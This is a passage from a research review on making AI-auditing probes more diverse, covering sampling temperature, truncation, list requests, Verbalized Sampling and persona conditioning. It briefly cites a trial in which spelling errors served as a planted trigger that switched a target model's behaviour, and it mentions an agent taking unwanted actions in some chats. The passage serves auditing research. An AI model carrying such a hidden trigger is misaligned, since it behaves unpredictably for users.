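Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the answer so far is "You could visit". Many places could follow, so the base model's most likely next word may have a probability of only 0.1, and the base model supplies the word. If that word is "New", the base model's probability for "York" might be 0.8, and the tuned model supplies the next word. The base model therefore writes where the answer could go in several directions, and raising the threshold makes it write more often. In practice, it contributed most at the start of an answer, which would suit a probe whose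 opening sets the situation.

Wang and colleagues compared methods by varying each one's settings, plotting variety against quality, and averaging the results over many pairs of measures. The area under their method's curve was 0.403, against 0.261 for the best rival. They also counted how often each method supplied one of the best combinations of variety and quality. By this count, the tuned model on its own led with 39.0%, against 32.7% for their method. When variety was measured by meaning rather than wording, their method led by 40.5% to 29.2%. They attribute the tuned model's success on wording to long, low-quality texts produced at high temperatures.

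Four human annotators also preferred the combined method. On one set of prompts, they judged its answers more diverse in 79% of comparisons and rated their quality at 4.04 out of 5, compared with 2.83 for the tuned model's answers.

Including a base model mattered more than the exact rule for switching between models. On one benchmark, choosing between the models at random gave an area of 0.451, close to the best rule's 0.474, although Wang and colleagues found that much of the random rule's variety was in wording. Two chat-tuned Llama models using the best rule reached an area of only 0.014.

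When the method was set too far towards variety, it tended to end answers early, which could cut off a long scenario before it reached its point. The best rule also needs both the tuned model and the base model's token probabilities, so outsiders can't use it with models that companies offer only in chat-tuned form.

### Filtering probes by quality

A simpler way to use a base model is to generate many drafts and reject the bad ones before they reach the target. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much work each step takes. Suppose writing and checking a draft takes one unit of work and running an audit takes 100. If 20% of the base model's drafts are usable, a perfect filter needs five drafts on average to find each usable probe, so the total is 105 units. For a chat-tuned model with 95% usable drafts, the total is only slightly lower, at about 101. Without a filter, the base model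 would need about 500 units per usable probe and the tuned model about 106. When checking a draft takes much less work than running an audit, filtering therefore removes much of the penalty that effective diversity places on base models for their low share of usable drafts.

Any filter makes mistakes, though, and it may wrongly reject the most valuable probes. Suppose one draft in a hundred is an odd but usable probe that would expose a hidden behaviour. By the coverage formula, the chance that 200 drafts include no such probe is 13%. If the judge rejects four in five of these probes, the chance that none is kept rises to 67%.

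Zhu and colleagues found signs of this kind of mistake. They showed a judge model one generated text among three real ones and asked it to pick out the generated one. Random guessing would be wrong 75% of the time, but on several tasks the judge was wrong more often, up to 93% of the time. They suggest that the judge mistook unusual real texts for generated ones because the generated texts resembled the most common pattern. A judge looking for realistic probes could reject unusual ones for the same reason.

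Reward scores are also unreliable. In Wang and colleagues' human evaluation, the combined method and the tuned model had almost the same average reward (5.85 and 5.93), but annotators rated the combined method's answers higher, by 1.2 points out of 5 on one set of prompts and 0.4 on the other. And if raters prefer typical text, as the theory of typicality bias proposes, a reward model trained on their choices will tend to score typical probes higher. Filtering with that model would remove some of the diversity that the tester gained by choosing a base model.

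Refining carries a similar risk. In Google DeepMind's trial with a planted trigger, spelling errors in the prompt made the target switch to British English. A filter that rewards good writing would probably reject a misspelled probe, and a refiner told to correct errors would fix the spelling, so the target would never receive the trigger.

A threshold for probes should therefore be lower and narrower than one for stories or training data. It should check only that the target could respond to the probe and that a judge could tell from the response whether the behaviour occurred. Unusual style, implausibility and lack of resemblance to existing tests are poor grounds for rejection when the aim is to find something unexpected, although realism matters if signs of a test might change the target's behaviour. Testers can also check the filter by running a small random sample of rejected probes.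 If these expose behaviours that the accepted ones miss, the threshold is too strict.

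## Experiments with temperature and with requests for several answers

Testers without a base model can still raise a chat-tuned generator's temperature or ask it for several different answers at once. The experiments below measured the variety of answers, stories and similar text, but none ran the output as probes on a target model. Some also counted rewordings as variety.

### How temperature works

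At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, pᵢ is its probability, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over all tokens. Suppose a generator has written "Ask the assistant to" and only three words can follow: "praise" with a score of 3, "deceive" with 2, and "seventeen", which makes no sense, with 0.

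| Temperature | "praise" | "deceive" | "seventeen" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.879 | 0.119 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.705 | 0.259 | 0.035 |
| 2 | 0.547 | 0.331 | 0.122 |

*Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) explains that the model always picks the top token at temperatures near zero, and that all tokens become almost equally likely at very high temperatures. In one example, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 makes "deceive" 1.3 times as likely but the nonsensical "seventeen" 3.5 times as likely. Over twenty such choices, the same increase lowers the chance of avoiding nonsense altogether from 49% to 7%.

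*A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) reports that applying temperature to whole answers, the impractical alternative described earlier, tends to keep the text coherent.

### What higher temperatures add

In the TruthfulQA experiments described earlier, Liu also sampled five answers to each of 50 questions at four temperatures. The number of questions whose answers formed only one cluster fell from 31 (62%) at a temperature of 0.3 to 19 (38%) at 1.5. A fivefold increase in temperature therefore produced a second cluster for only twelve more questions.

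Even this effect is uncertain, because each percentage has a standard error of about seven points. In a separate test with 50 questions and ten answers each, the share was 32% at temperature 1, lower than the 38% at 1.5. Taking more answers makes a single cluster less likely, but going from five answers to ten on the full benchmark lowered the share by only about two points.

The extra clusters may also contain nothing new, because Liu's method groups answers mostly by wording. Of the benchmark's 790 questions, 322 had answers that formed several clusters by wording (3.3 on average) but only one by embeddings. Embeddings may merge answers that differ in meaning, but the safest reading is that temperature added variety in wording, with no evidence yet that it added variety in meaning.

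*Expressing Social Emotions* (2026), which asked models for numerical ratings, also checked whether the output stayed coherent. The researchers first tried a temperature of 2.0, which produced gibberish, and then 1.5, at which all the proprietary models were coherent. Higher temperatures mainly changed the format and length of the replies. Models strayed from the scoring template and added irrelevant text, but their ratings stayed largely the same. Phi, an open model, became so wordy that it stopped giving scores. A generator that behaved this way would produce more unusable probes but no new ideas.

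In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), Phi-3's survey answers also remained too uniform even at high temperatures, and the researchers chose a temperature of 0.9 partly to limit invalid replies. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) compared temperatures of 0 and 1 in two languages and found no systematic effect on stylistic features, but it did not test whether the content changed.

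Changing how a model reaches its answer can increase diversity as much as a large rise in temperature. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models that thought in various languages before answering, with fifteen samples per request. Mixing languages at temperature 1.0 gave about as much diversity as thinking in English at 2.0, and mixing languages at a higher temperature gave even more.

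A tester could also divide the samples among several temperatures. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) examined this for problems that count as solved if any one of K attempts is correct, much as a search succeeds if any one probe triggers the behaviour. Even the best possible mixture usually gave only modest gains over a single temperature tuned for the number of attempts. A tester tuning a generator's temperature should count distinct usable probes, since Shypula and colleagues found that effective diversity falls at both very low and very high temperatures.

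### Cutting off unlikely tokens

Truncation methods remove unlikely tokens before each draw, which is meant to make high temperatures safer. *Top-k sampling* keeps the k most likely tokens. *Nucleus sampling*, also called top-p, keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. *Min-p sampling* keeps every token whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the top token's. In the example at temperature 2, nucleus sampling with p = 0.85 keeps "praise" and "deceive", which add up to 0.878, and drops "seventeen". Min-p with a fraction of 0.3 requires a probability of at least 0.164, so it also drops "seventeen". The remaining probabilities become 0.62 and 0.38. Removing "seventeen" at temperature 1 would instead give 0.73 and 0.27.

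This works only because the nonsensical word has the lowest score. In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether real models also rank nonsensical tokens lowest. They took a partly written answer, tried many next tokens, and let the model finish each version with its most likely continuation. A judge model then decided whether each answer was valid.

Valid and invalid tokens were mixed far down the ranking. In a story-writing test with a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, the researchers moved the cutoff from the first token to the 80,000th. As they did, the share of kept tokens that were valid fell sharply near the start, while the share of valid continuations that remained possible rose only slowly. A strict cutoff therefore excludes many valid tokens, and a loose one lets in many invalid ones. Larger models did only slightly better.

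These losses multiply as the text gets longer. If a cutoff keeps 80% of the valid continuations at each of ten positions, only 11% of the valid answers remain possible. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove a general version of this for any method that keeps only the top-ranked tokens, if good and bad tokens are mixed at enough positions. They measured up to three consecutive tokens, and the trade-off worsened with each added token.

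However, the proof counts paraphrases as separate valid texts. A cutoff could rule out 99% of the possible texts and still leave at least one wording of every hypothesis. The number of ideas that truncation removes is therefore still unknown.

Liu tested nucleus sampling at temperature 1 on 200 questions with ten answers each. All ten answers fell into a single cluster for 28.5% of the questions without truncation, 30.0% with p = 0.95 and 33.5% with p = 0.9. Liu concludes that other sampling methods cannot undo the narrowing, but the experiment was unlikely to show otherwise, because its three alternatives (the two nucleus settings and a temperature of 0.7) all restrict the model more than the untruncated baseline does. A fairer test would combine truncation with a high temperature.

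### Repeated sampling and requests for another answer

When a tester sends the same request ten times, the model writes each answer without seeing the others. If one answer has a probability of 0.9, all ten will be identical 35% of the time. In a list, each new answer depends on the ones already written, so the model can avoid repeating them. This happened in West and Potts's experiments, where the chat-tuned models' lists of random integers contained too few repeats to be random.

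*NOVELTYBENCH*, by Zhang and colleagues, measures both situations. It contains 100 prompts written by the team and 1,000 real ones from WildChat. The team's own prompts ask for random choices, facts with many correct answers, creative writing and opinions. The team used GPT-4o to select WildChat prompts that allow varied answers, and GPT-4o's choices agreed with human labels in 85 of 100 cases. The benchmark counts differences in meaning, so two stories with the same plot and different character names count as one.

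The team first sampled ten separate answers to each prompt from 20 chat-tuned models at temperature 1.

| Model family | Models tested | Average distinct answers in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 and 3.5 | 3 | 1.76 to 2.04 |
| Gemini 1.5 and 2.0 | 4 | 1.85 to 2.83 |
| GPT-4o | 2 | 2.65 to 2.88 |
| Command R | 3 | 2.68 to 3.58 |
| Gemma 2 | 3 | 3.03 to 5.66 |
| Llama 3 | 5 | 2.49 to 6.74 |

Twelve of the 20 models averaged fewer than three distinct answers. Larger models in a family were often less varied. In the Gemma 2 family, variety fell with each increase in size, though the largest Llama model (3.20) was more varied than the 70B one (2.49). These models date from 2024 and early 2025, but the problem persists. Banayeeanzade and colleagues report that GPT-5.5, when asked for a random city, repeatedly named Valparaíso in Chile.

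Zhang and colleagues then tried four ways of getting eight answers from Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro to each of the 100 prompts they had written:

- sending the same prompt again;
- sending a different paraphrase of the prompt each time;
- adding a system message that told the model to give every user a novel answer;
- asking for a different answer while keeping the earlier ones in the conversation.

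Paraphrases and the system message increased diversity only slightly. Asking for a different answer brought all three models to roughly the diversity of eight human writers. The writers were all members of the team at one university, so a broader group would probably have been more varied. One prompt asked for a name for a dappled-grey filly living in the mountains. In five separate samples, GPT-4o suggested "Silver Mist" or "Silvermist" three times, and "Luna Cascade" and "Luna Mist" once each. The human suggestions included "Oolong", "Winter" and "Greg".

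This suggests that testers would gain little diversity by rewording the request for a probe, but could gain a lot by showing the generator its earlier probes. The benchmark's classifier classified the extra answers as different in meaning, but probes that differ by that standard could still test the same hypothesis.

### Long lists and weak answers

A tester can also ask for the whole set in one reply. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *No Single Best Model for Diversity* that this gave more diverse answers than asking for one or two at a time. They collected 50 answers per question from each of 18 open models and measured the total quality of the distinct answers as a share of the best possible total.

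For questions with a fixed set of correct answers, such as countries in North America, the best model found 96.9% of them. On WildChat requests, the best model overall reached only 23.8%, mainly because its answers were poor, with an average quality of about 3 out of 10. The reward model that scored them may have given some low scores because they were unusual. Repetition was a smaller problem, since an average of 42.6 of the model's 50 answers were distinct in the team's test set. A long list of probes could likewise contain many different items but few worth running.

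### Verbalized Sampling

*Verbalized Sampling*, by a separate team of Zhang and colleagues, asks the model for a list of, say, five responses and also for the probability of each. A variant asks only for responses with a probability below 0.10, which pushes the model towards unusual ones.

The idea follows from the team's theory of typicality bias. If tuning has concentrated a model's output on its most typical reply, a request for one joke will keep producing the same joke, but the most typical reply to a request for a list contains several jokes. The team argues that a request for jokes with probabilities should produce a reply that resembles the range of jokes the model learned in pretraining. To support this, they asked Claude 4 Sonnet for US states with probabilities. Averaged over ten trials, the probabilities it gave closely matched how often the states appeared in a large pretraining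 dataset. This supports the explanation only weakly, because matching the frequency of state names is much easier than reproducing the range of possible stories.

The main experiments used models from the GPT, Gemini, Claude, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. The team collected 30 poems, stories or jokes for each of 100 prompts per task. When they asked for lists, they requested five at a time. They scored diversity by subtracting the mean cosine similarity of the embeddings from one and multiplying the result by 100. An earlier version of the paper gives the averages across models.

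| Task | One answer per request | List of five | List of five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise the 1.6- to 2.1-fold gain over single requests. But the plain list alone provided 66% of that gain for poems, 59% for stories and 89% for jokes. Asking for another answer in each new turn worked almost as well as a list for jokes (57.6), but less well for poems (14.9) and stories (26.0).

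The team also asked people to rate pairs of responses from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). Jokes scored 1.83 with single requests, 2.93 with a plain list, and 3.01 with a list that included probabilities. The raters compared set-ups and punchlines, so the jokes differed more in content, and almost all of the increase came from asking for a list. Stories barely changed with a plain list (2.74 to 2.76) but reached 3.06 with probabilities.

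The published stories show the same kind of change. When asked to continue "Without a goodbye," a model wrote three stories in which a woman called Elara vanishes from her home. With Verbalized Sampling, it wrote about a friend's farewell email, the last star going out, and a DJ collapsing during a dance. A generator that varied its test scenarios this much could well lead to new hypotheses.

Verbalized Sampling seems better suited to large models, since its gain in diversity was 1.5 to 2 times greater for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro than for their smaller versions. Asking for a plain list and using the basic form of Verbalized Sampling both lowered quality somewhat, but less in the larger models. Telling the model to think step by step first produced the most varied poems (a diversity score of 25.8) and kept quality high. On poems, Verbalized Sampling also balanced diversity and quality better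 than the other two requests across six temperatures from 0.4 to 1.4. Adding nucleus or min-p sampling improved the balance further.

### How much base-model diversity comes back

The paper's most quoted figure, that Verbalized Sampling recovers 66.8% of the base model's diversity, comes from a single experiment on poems with the 70B models of the Tulu 3 family. The base model's diversity score was 45.4. With single requests, the score fell to 20.8 after instruction tuning and to 10.8 after DPO, or 23.8% of the base model's score. With Verbalized Sampling, it stayed at about 30 throughout post-training. The 66.8% figure is for the model after DPO.

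By the same figures, post-training removed 34.6 points and Verbalized Sampling restored about 19.5, or 56%, of them. The score also does not measure quality. If some of the base model's poems were incoherent, its score of 45.4 overstates its useful variety, and the method recovers a larger share of that variety than these percentages suggest. The result is based on embeddings of poems and may not hold for test scenarios.

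Two other experiments are closer to what a tester needs. In the first, Zhang and colleagues used 40 questions with at least 20 correct answers each, such as "Name a US state", and collected 100 answers to each in batches of 20. Verbalized Sampling found more of the correct answers than single requests or plain lists did, and nearly all its answers were correct. The additional answers differed in meaning, as Ohio and Texas do, and not just in wording. But the possible answers were already well known, whereas an open-ended search is meant to find behaviours that are not.

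In the second experiment, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote 1,000 competition maths problems with each type of request. The team trained three small Qwen models on the problems and tested the models on three maths benchmarks. Their average accuracy was 32.8% before training. It was 30.6% after training on problems from single requests, 34.3% with plain lists and 36.1% with Verbalized Sampling. The more varied problems were therefore more useful for training, although accuracy doesn't measure how many kinds of problem each set contained.

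A list prevents repetition only within one reply, so six separate lists of five could all contain the same five ideas. The team's multi-turn version keeps the earlier lists in the conversation and asks for five more. It raised the diversity score only slightly, from 21.9 to 23.2 for poems and from 62.5 to 62.8 for jokes, but raised accuracy in the maths experiment to 37.5%. Asking for more answers at once also increases variety, though quality drops if the list is too long. Since a single audit scenario can be several hundred tokens long, a tester might do better to ask for a list of one-sentence ideas, keep one idea per hypothesis, and have the generator develop each separately.

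## Experiments with personas

A tester can also vary a generator's output by asking it to write as a different person each time, a technique called *persona conditioning*. Most of the studies below measured the variety of answers. The study closest to real testing counted how many tasks an agent failed, but not how many different ways it failed.

### How persona conditioning works

1. The tester collects a set of descriptions, such as "a retired nurse who distrusts banks", by writing them, sampling a dataset or asking a model for them.
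2. The generator receives the same request once per description and writes a probe each time.
3. The tester pools the probes.

A persona can describe the author of the test or the user who appears in it. Prompting the generator with "You are a fraud investigator. Write a test for an AI assistant" might produce a hypothesis that it wouldn't otherwise generate. Telling the generator to play an impatient customer changes who is asking, but the tester still has to supply the hypothesis.

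Each persona description in effect creates a slightly different generator, so sampling with several personas is like pooling samples from several generators. Suppose a generator writes a certain kind of probe with probability 0.001, but one of ten personas raises this to 0.1. Two hundred samples without personas have an 82% chance of containing no probe of that kind, compared with 10% for twenty samples from each of the ten personas.

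This gain disappears if the generator ignores the descriptions, or if the descriptions are too similar for any of them to raise the probability. The generator may also turn each person into a caricature, such as a nurse who asks only about nursing, which adds a topic but perhaps no new hypothesis.

### Personas spread over questionnaire answers

Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026) report in *Persona Generators* that simply asking a chat-tuned model for diverse people tends to produce a cluster of stereotypes. They wanted sets of personas that include rare and extreme users, who often cause the worst failures but make up little of a realistic population, so they searched automatically for a better program to write them.

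1. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 50 questionnaires. Each had a setting, usually two or three axes of attitude, and statements to rate on a five-point scale. One covered job losses to AI in 2035, with one axis for threat and one for opportunity.
2. For each questionnaire, the program had Gemma 3 27B sketch 25 people at different points along the axes, then expand each sketch into a full description.
3. Gemma answered the questionnaire as each person, with its memory reset after every question. The average answer on each axis gave the persona a position.
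4. AlphaEvolve, a system that uses a language model to rewrite code and keeps the versions that score best, revised the program over 500 rounds.

The score combined six measures of how the personas' positions were spread: coverage of the answer space, the volume of the smallest convex shape around all the personas, the smallest and average distances between them, the radius of the largest empty region, and the KL divergence from an even spread. Average distance alone would not be enough because, like average cosine similarity, it doesn't show how the personas are grouped.

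The table gives coverage and volume on ten questionnaires that the search never used. The last column shows how much of the human range 100 personas covered in a separate comparison with 1,000 people who had taken a standard personality test.

| Source of personas | Coverage | Volume | Human range covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved program | 0.82 | 0.36 | 62.9% |
| Nemotron, a dataset based on US demographics | 0.73 | 0.24 | 51.5% |
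| Program improved by Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.65 | 0.18 | 54.1% |
| Concordia, which invents formative memories | 0.49 | 0.05 | 44.0% |
| A name and nothing else | 0.44 | 0.02 | 28.1% |

Three judge models rated 93% to 99% of the evolved personas as realistic, and 98% gave personality answers within the human range, so the extra spread did not come from absurd characters. The program also worked with other models. With Qwen 3.5 27B in place of Gemma, coverage was 0.81 and the volume rose to 0.61.

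However, the program receives the axes as part of its input. If it describes somebody as terrified of losing their job to AI, the model only has to follow the description to give matching answers. The held-out questionnaires had new axes, but the program received those too. This shows that a chat-tuned model can express attitudes it rarely expresses unprompted, once somebody names them, but a tester looking for unexpected behaviour doesn't know which axes matter.

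In two further tasks, Paglieri and colleagues had personas write free text, telling jokes and responding to a car crash. Personas from the comparison methods stayed polite and cooperative even when a distracted driver had badly damaged their car, while some of the evolved personas got angry. The evolved personas also told a wider range of jokes. Their texts were more spread out when measured with embeddings, although the team warns that it is hard to separate differences in meaning from differences in style using embeddings.

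The car crash is the more useful result for a tester. An assistant that handles polite users well may behave differently with a furious one, and a tester whose generator never writes furious users would miss this. The experiment had no target model, so it didn't measure how often assistants behave differently.

### Personas chosen to be far apart

In *Breaking Homogeneity*, Moon, Cho and colleagues (2026) asked whether the choice of personas matters or any random set would do. They embedded each persona's description and compared two ways of choosing a small set from a larger pool.

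*Coverage* picks personas so that as many of the pool as possible are close to at least one of them. *Dispersion* picks personas so that the smallest distance between any two is as large as possible. Suppose five personas lie on a line at 0, 4, 5, 6 and 10, and the tester can use two. Dispersion picks 0 and 10. Coverage, with a target of representing four of the five, picks 5, which also represents 4 and 6, and either 0 or 10.

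They also used models to write new personas. One method sampled evenly across regions of the embedding space and then selected for coverage. The other, which they call evolution, repeatedly rewrote personas to move them into sparsely populated regions and then selected for dispersion. The evolved set was the most spread out, with a smallest distance of 24.4 compared with 13.7 for a random set. However, only 0.2% of the original pool lay within the radius that Moon and colleagues used to measure coverage. Such low coverage would be a serious fault in an opinion survey, but not necessarily in a search for rare failures.

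They then gave the personas to Gemma 4 31B, a chat-tuned model, for three tasks. The Alternative Uses Task asks for unusual uses of an everyday object, such as a tin can. Infinity-Chat is a dataset of open-ended requests. The Divergent Association Task asks for ten nouns that are as unrelated as possible. None of the persona sets was tuned for these tasks.

In the table for the Alternative Uses Task, originality is the average embedding distance from common uses. The number of categories is approximate because it is calculated from the published rate of distinct categories per valid use. For the creativity prompt without personas, that rate is calculated from the reported gain from adding personas.

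| Request | Originality | Categories in 25 uses |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | 10.8 | 7 |
| Task with random personas | 11.9 | 8 |
| Task with evolved personas | 13.6 | 11 |
| Creativity prompt, no personas | 17.2 | 12 |
| Creativity prompt with evolved personas | 17.7 | 14 |

Random personas helped a little, and carefully chosen, evolved personas helped more. But simply asking for creative answers increased originality more than twice as much as the evolved personas did. Combining the two produced the most varied uses, but the average usefulness rating fell from 4.30 with the task alone to 4.08 with evolved personas and 3.38 with both.

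On Infinity-Chat, the mean cosine similarity between answers fell from 0.946 to 0.864 with random personas and to 0.798 with evolved ones, so random personas achieved just over half of the reduction that evolved ones did. Answers from different personas were further apart than answers from the same persona, by 0.068 for the random set and 0.126 for the evolved one, so the model was clearly using the descriptions. Murthy and colleagues, as described earlier, also compared variation between and within simulated people, and found their models far less varied than real populations. Moon and colleagues had no human group to compare with.

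They emphasize how well personas combine with other methods, including a debate technique that makes the model reason in several different ways. Adding evolved personas to this technique lowered the similarity of Infinity-Chat answers from 0.929 to 0.900. But personas alone had lowered it to 0.798, so adding the debate undid most of the personas' effect. A generator that reasons at length before writing might drift back towards its usual ideas in the same way.

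Random personas made almost no difference on the word task, where the average score was 89.15 with them and 89.13 without. The model was already instructed to choose unrelated nouns, so personas may have added little variety.

Across 14 configurations, sets with more distance between personas tended to produce more varied answers. The correlation was 0.40 for alternative uses and 0.55 for Infinity-Chat, but the 90% interval for alternative uses ran from −0.19 to 0.78. Matched pairs of configurations provide better evidence, because switching from coverage to dispersion increased the variety of answers on both tasks in all six pairs.

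### Difficult customers and failing agents

Most companies that test customer service agents use another model to play the customer. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) reports that these simulated customers tend to be cooperative, consistent and quick to supply every detail, so an agent that does well with them may fail with real people. The researchers evolved a program that writes more realistic customers.

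Its personas were based on axes of behaviour rather than demographic groups. The initial axes were terseness, scepticism, frustration and ambiguity, and each axis was either on or off for a given persona. The program then wrote instructions for playing each persona as a customer, and the search could rewrite the axes and the prompts. The search rewarded conversations that resembled those of real customers on 19 features, such as words per message and how often the customer objected. It also rewarded sets of personas that covered the range of real customers.

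In one experiment on retail tasks, ten evolved personas per task scored 0.60 for coverage of human behaviour, close to the 0.61 scored by small groups of real customers. Ten personas from a single request to a model scored 0.10. Human judges thought simulated customers with evolved personas were human in 80% of cases, about as often as for real people, compared with 47% for the default simulated customer.

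The search found the difficult behaviour in the data. When the team started the search from polite, forthcoming, trusting and patient axes instead, the resulting personas still matched real customers about as well.

Even so, the finished instructions lost some of the variety in the axes. For one task, in which a customer wants to exchange a fleece jacket, the published personas include an anxious commuter, a meticulous legal clerk and a software engineer in a hurry. The clerk and the engineer both had the axis for withholding information switched off, but their instructions, like the commuter's, still required the simulator to hold back the customer's email address. A likely cause appears in one published version of the evolved program, where the prompt requires the model to describe how every user will frustrate the agent and to make each of them forget or lose something.

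The most direct evidence that difficult customers reveal failures comes from a stress test with four hand-written personas from earlier work: sceptical, incoherent, impatient and confused. An agent based on Gemma 4 31B completed 65% of 40 retail tasks with the default customer and 15% to 22.5% with the difficult ones. On 20 airline tasks, its success rate fell from 65% to between 35% and 40%.

These large drops show that tests with the default customer had missed many failures, but not how many kinds of failure there were. The agent might have failed twenty more tasks for the same reason, such as giving up when a customer didn't supply an order number. The persona may also have caused some of the failures, because a customer who never gives the necessary details can make a task impossible.

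*AgentWorld* (2026), a similar system that builds users from personality scores, makes the stronger claim that patient and impatient users expose completely different failures on the same task. Establishing that would require reading the transcripts and grouping the failures by cause, because a lower success rate isn't enough evidence.

Tests with real people support the view that default simulated customers are too easy. An agent trained on conversations with these simulated customers completed 67.5% of retail tasks and 65% of airline tasks in simulation, but only 29.5% of chats with human participants across both kinds of task. The gap may be partly technical, because the system ended a chat whenever a reply took more than 90 seconds.

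A second agent, whose training also included the evolved personas, completed 36.4% of its chats with people, 6.9 percentage points more than the first agent. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* reports this as a 23% relative improvement. The difference is about one standard error for samples this size if we treat the chats as independent, but in an analysis that compared the agents within each task, the second agent's odds of success were about twice as high. The second agent also took unwanted actions in fewer chats, 10.2% instead of 18.6%. This is indirect evidence that the personas had exposed weaknesses worth training on.

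### Caricatured and flattened groups

Personas based on gender, race, age or disability carry an extra risk of stereotyping. Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) found in *Marked Personas* that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used more stereotypes to describe imagined people than human writers did when given the same prompts. A tester who has a model write the persona descriptions may therefore start with a stereotyped set.

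The model can then exaggerate them further. Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, call an output a caricature if it is recognisably different from the default answer and plays up the persona at the expense of the topic. They had GPT-4 write comments on a topic as a particular persona, comments on the same topic as simply "a person", and comments as the persona with no topic given. They then identified the words typical of the persona and those typical of the topic, and measured how far each set of comments leaned towards the persona:

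exaggeration = (s − t) / (p − t)

Here s is the score for the persona's comments on the topic, t is the score for the comments by "a person", and p is the score for the persona's comments without a topic. If s is 0.3, t is 0.1 and p is 0.5, the exaggeration is 0.5. A value of 0 means the persona discusses the topic as "a person" does, and 1 means it talks as it does when given no topic.

In simulated interviews, a classifier could distinguish each of the 14 specific personas from "a person" more than 95% of the time, so GPT-4 was using the descriptions, but it often used them badly. When asked for a nonbinary person's comment on computers and electronics, it wrote about identity issues instead. In comments for an online forum, it exaggerated the nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas most.

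Caricature also depended on the topic. It was greatest for broad, uncontroversial topics such as health and declined as topics became more specific. A tester who asks for "a health question from a Hispanic user" therefore risks getting a stereotype, while asking about a missed dose of a named medicine gives the model something else to write about. A low exaggeration score doesn't rule out stereotypes, though. The women GPT-4 simulated scored low, but one of them, given no topic, wrote enthusiastically about her new vacuum cleaner.

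*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared four chat-tuned models with 3,200 people. Some participants answered questions as members of a group, and others imitated a group they did not belong to. If the models portrayed groups accurately, their answers should have been closer to the members' answers than to the imitators'.

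For several groups, the models' answers were closer to the imitations. On a question about what life is like for members of a group, this happened in 18 of 24 comparisons for people with impaired vision, 16 for non-binary people and 23 for White people. When asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned being unable to see crowds at the border. The effect did not appear when the models rated the toxicity of messages or did similar annotation tasks, where personas changed the answers very little.

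The team also found that the models flattened groups, giving answers that varied less than those of the groups' members. Raising the temperature reduced the flattening but did not remove it. Replacing a label such as "Black man" with a name such as "Darnell Pierre" often made the answers more like those of group members.

None of these findings comes from a base model, so they can't show whether base models do better. Wang and colleagues trace both problems to pretraining on web text. Their explanation for misportrayal is plausible, since web pages rarely state their author's identity and text that mentions a group may well come from outsiders. A base model would learn from the same pages, so it could misportray groups too.

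Their explanation for flattening is less convincing. They argue that the standard training loss rewards likely text and so discourages minority answers. But if 30% of a group would give an answer, a model minimises that loss by giving that answer a 30% probability. Sampling at temperature 1 would then reproduce the minority view. Other causes, including post-training, could explain the flattening better. The survey experiments described earlier fit post-training as a cause, since Llama 3.1 70B Base gave more varied answers than people did, and its post-trained relatives gave less varied ones. A base model may therefore flatten groups less while misportraying them just as often, but nobody in these studies tested that.

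### New hypotheses or a new voice

The Alternative Uses Task provides the best evidence that personas can change ideas as well as style. Evolved personas raised the number of categories of use by about half. Using a tin can as a lantern is a different idea from using it as a drum, whichever persona suggests it. Similarity scores for open-ended answers are harder to interpret because embeddings mix style with meaning.

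The simulated customers' instructions, by contrast, state that the persona affects "HOW you communicate, NOT WHAT you want or need". This is deliberate, so that the same scoring can apply to every customer. But it also prevents the personas from producing new tasks, such as trying to get a refund on somebody else's order.

For some behaviours, however, the voice triggers the failure. An agent might break its refund policy only when a customer gets angry, so polite requests would never reveal the problem. Varying the voice therefore tests whether the target behaves differently depending on how somebody speaks to it. It won't find a behaviour that depends on an unusual situation unless the persona includes that situation.

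Personas with particular knowledge or circumstances seem more useful than demographic labels. A night-shift pharmacist knows how a drug order can go wrong, which could suggest a test. "A 35-year-old Hispanic woman" gives the model little to draw on except assumptions about the group.

A direct test would apply the personas to the authoring model. Each persona would write a one-sentence hypothesis about the target in plain language, so that differences in style would not count as variety. The researchers would then compare the number of distinct hypotheses with the number the same model produces when asked for a list of the same length. This comparison matters because asking for a list is simpler, and because the plain creativity prompt produced slightly more categories than the best set of personas.

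## Comparisons across model families and mixed sets of generators

As the arithmetic of pooling showed, mixing generators widens a search only where they miss different prompts. Researchers have measured how much models from different families overlap in their answers, their mistakes and the software tests they write. One study compared a single model with a pair of models on an equal budget, though it counted good answers to users' requests. None of these studies ran generated test prompts on a target language model.

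### The Artificial Hivemind

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) provide the best-known evidence that models from different companies give similar answers. They started with 37,426 messages from WildChat, had GPT-4o pick out those with many possible good answers, and published the resulting 26,070 requests as Infinity-Chat. More than half ask for creative writing, and 15.2% ask for brainstorming, the category closest to writing test ideas.

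For the main experiment, Jiang and colleagues took 100 of these requests and sampled 50 answers to each from more than 70 models, at temperature 1 with nucleus sampling (p = 0.9). They measured similarity as the mean cosine similarity between the answers' embeddings. Among the 25 models they describe in detail, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 averaged 0.82 with one of Alibaba's Qwen models and 0.81 with GPT-4o.

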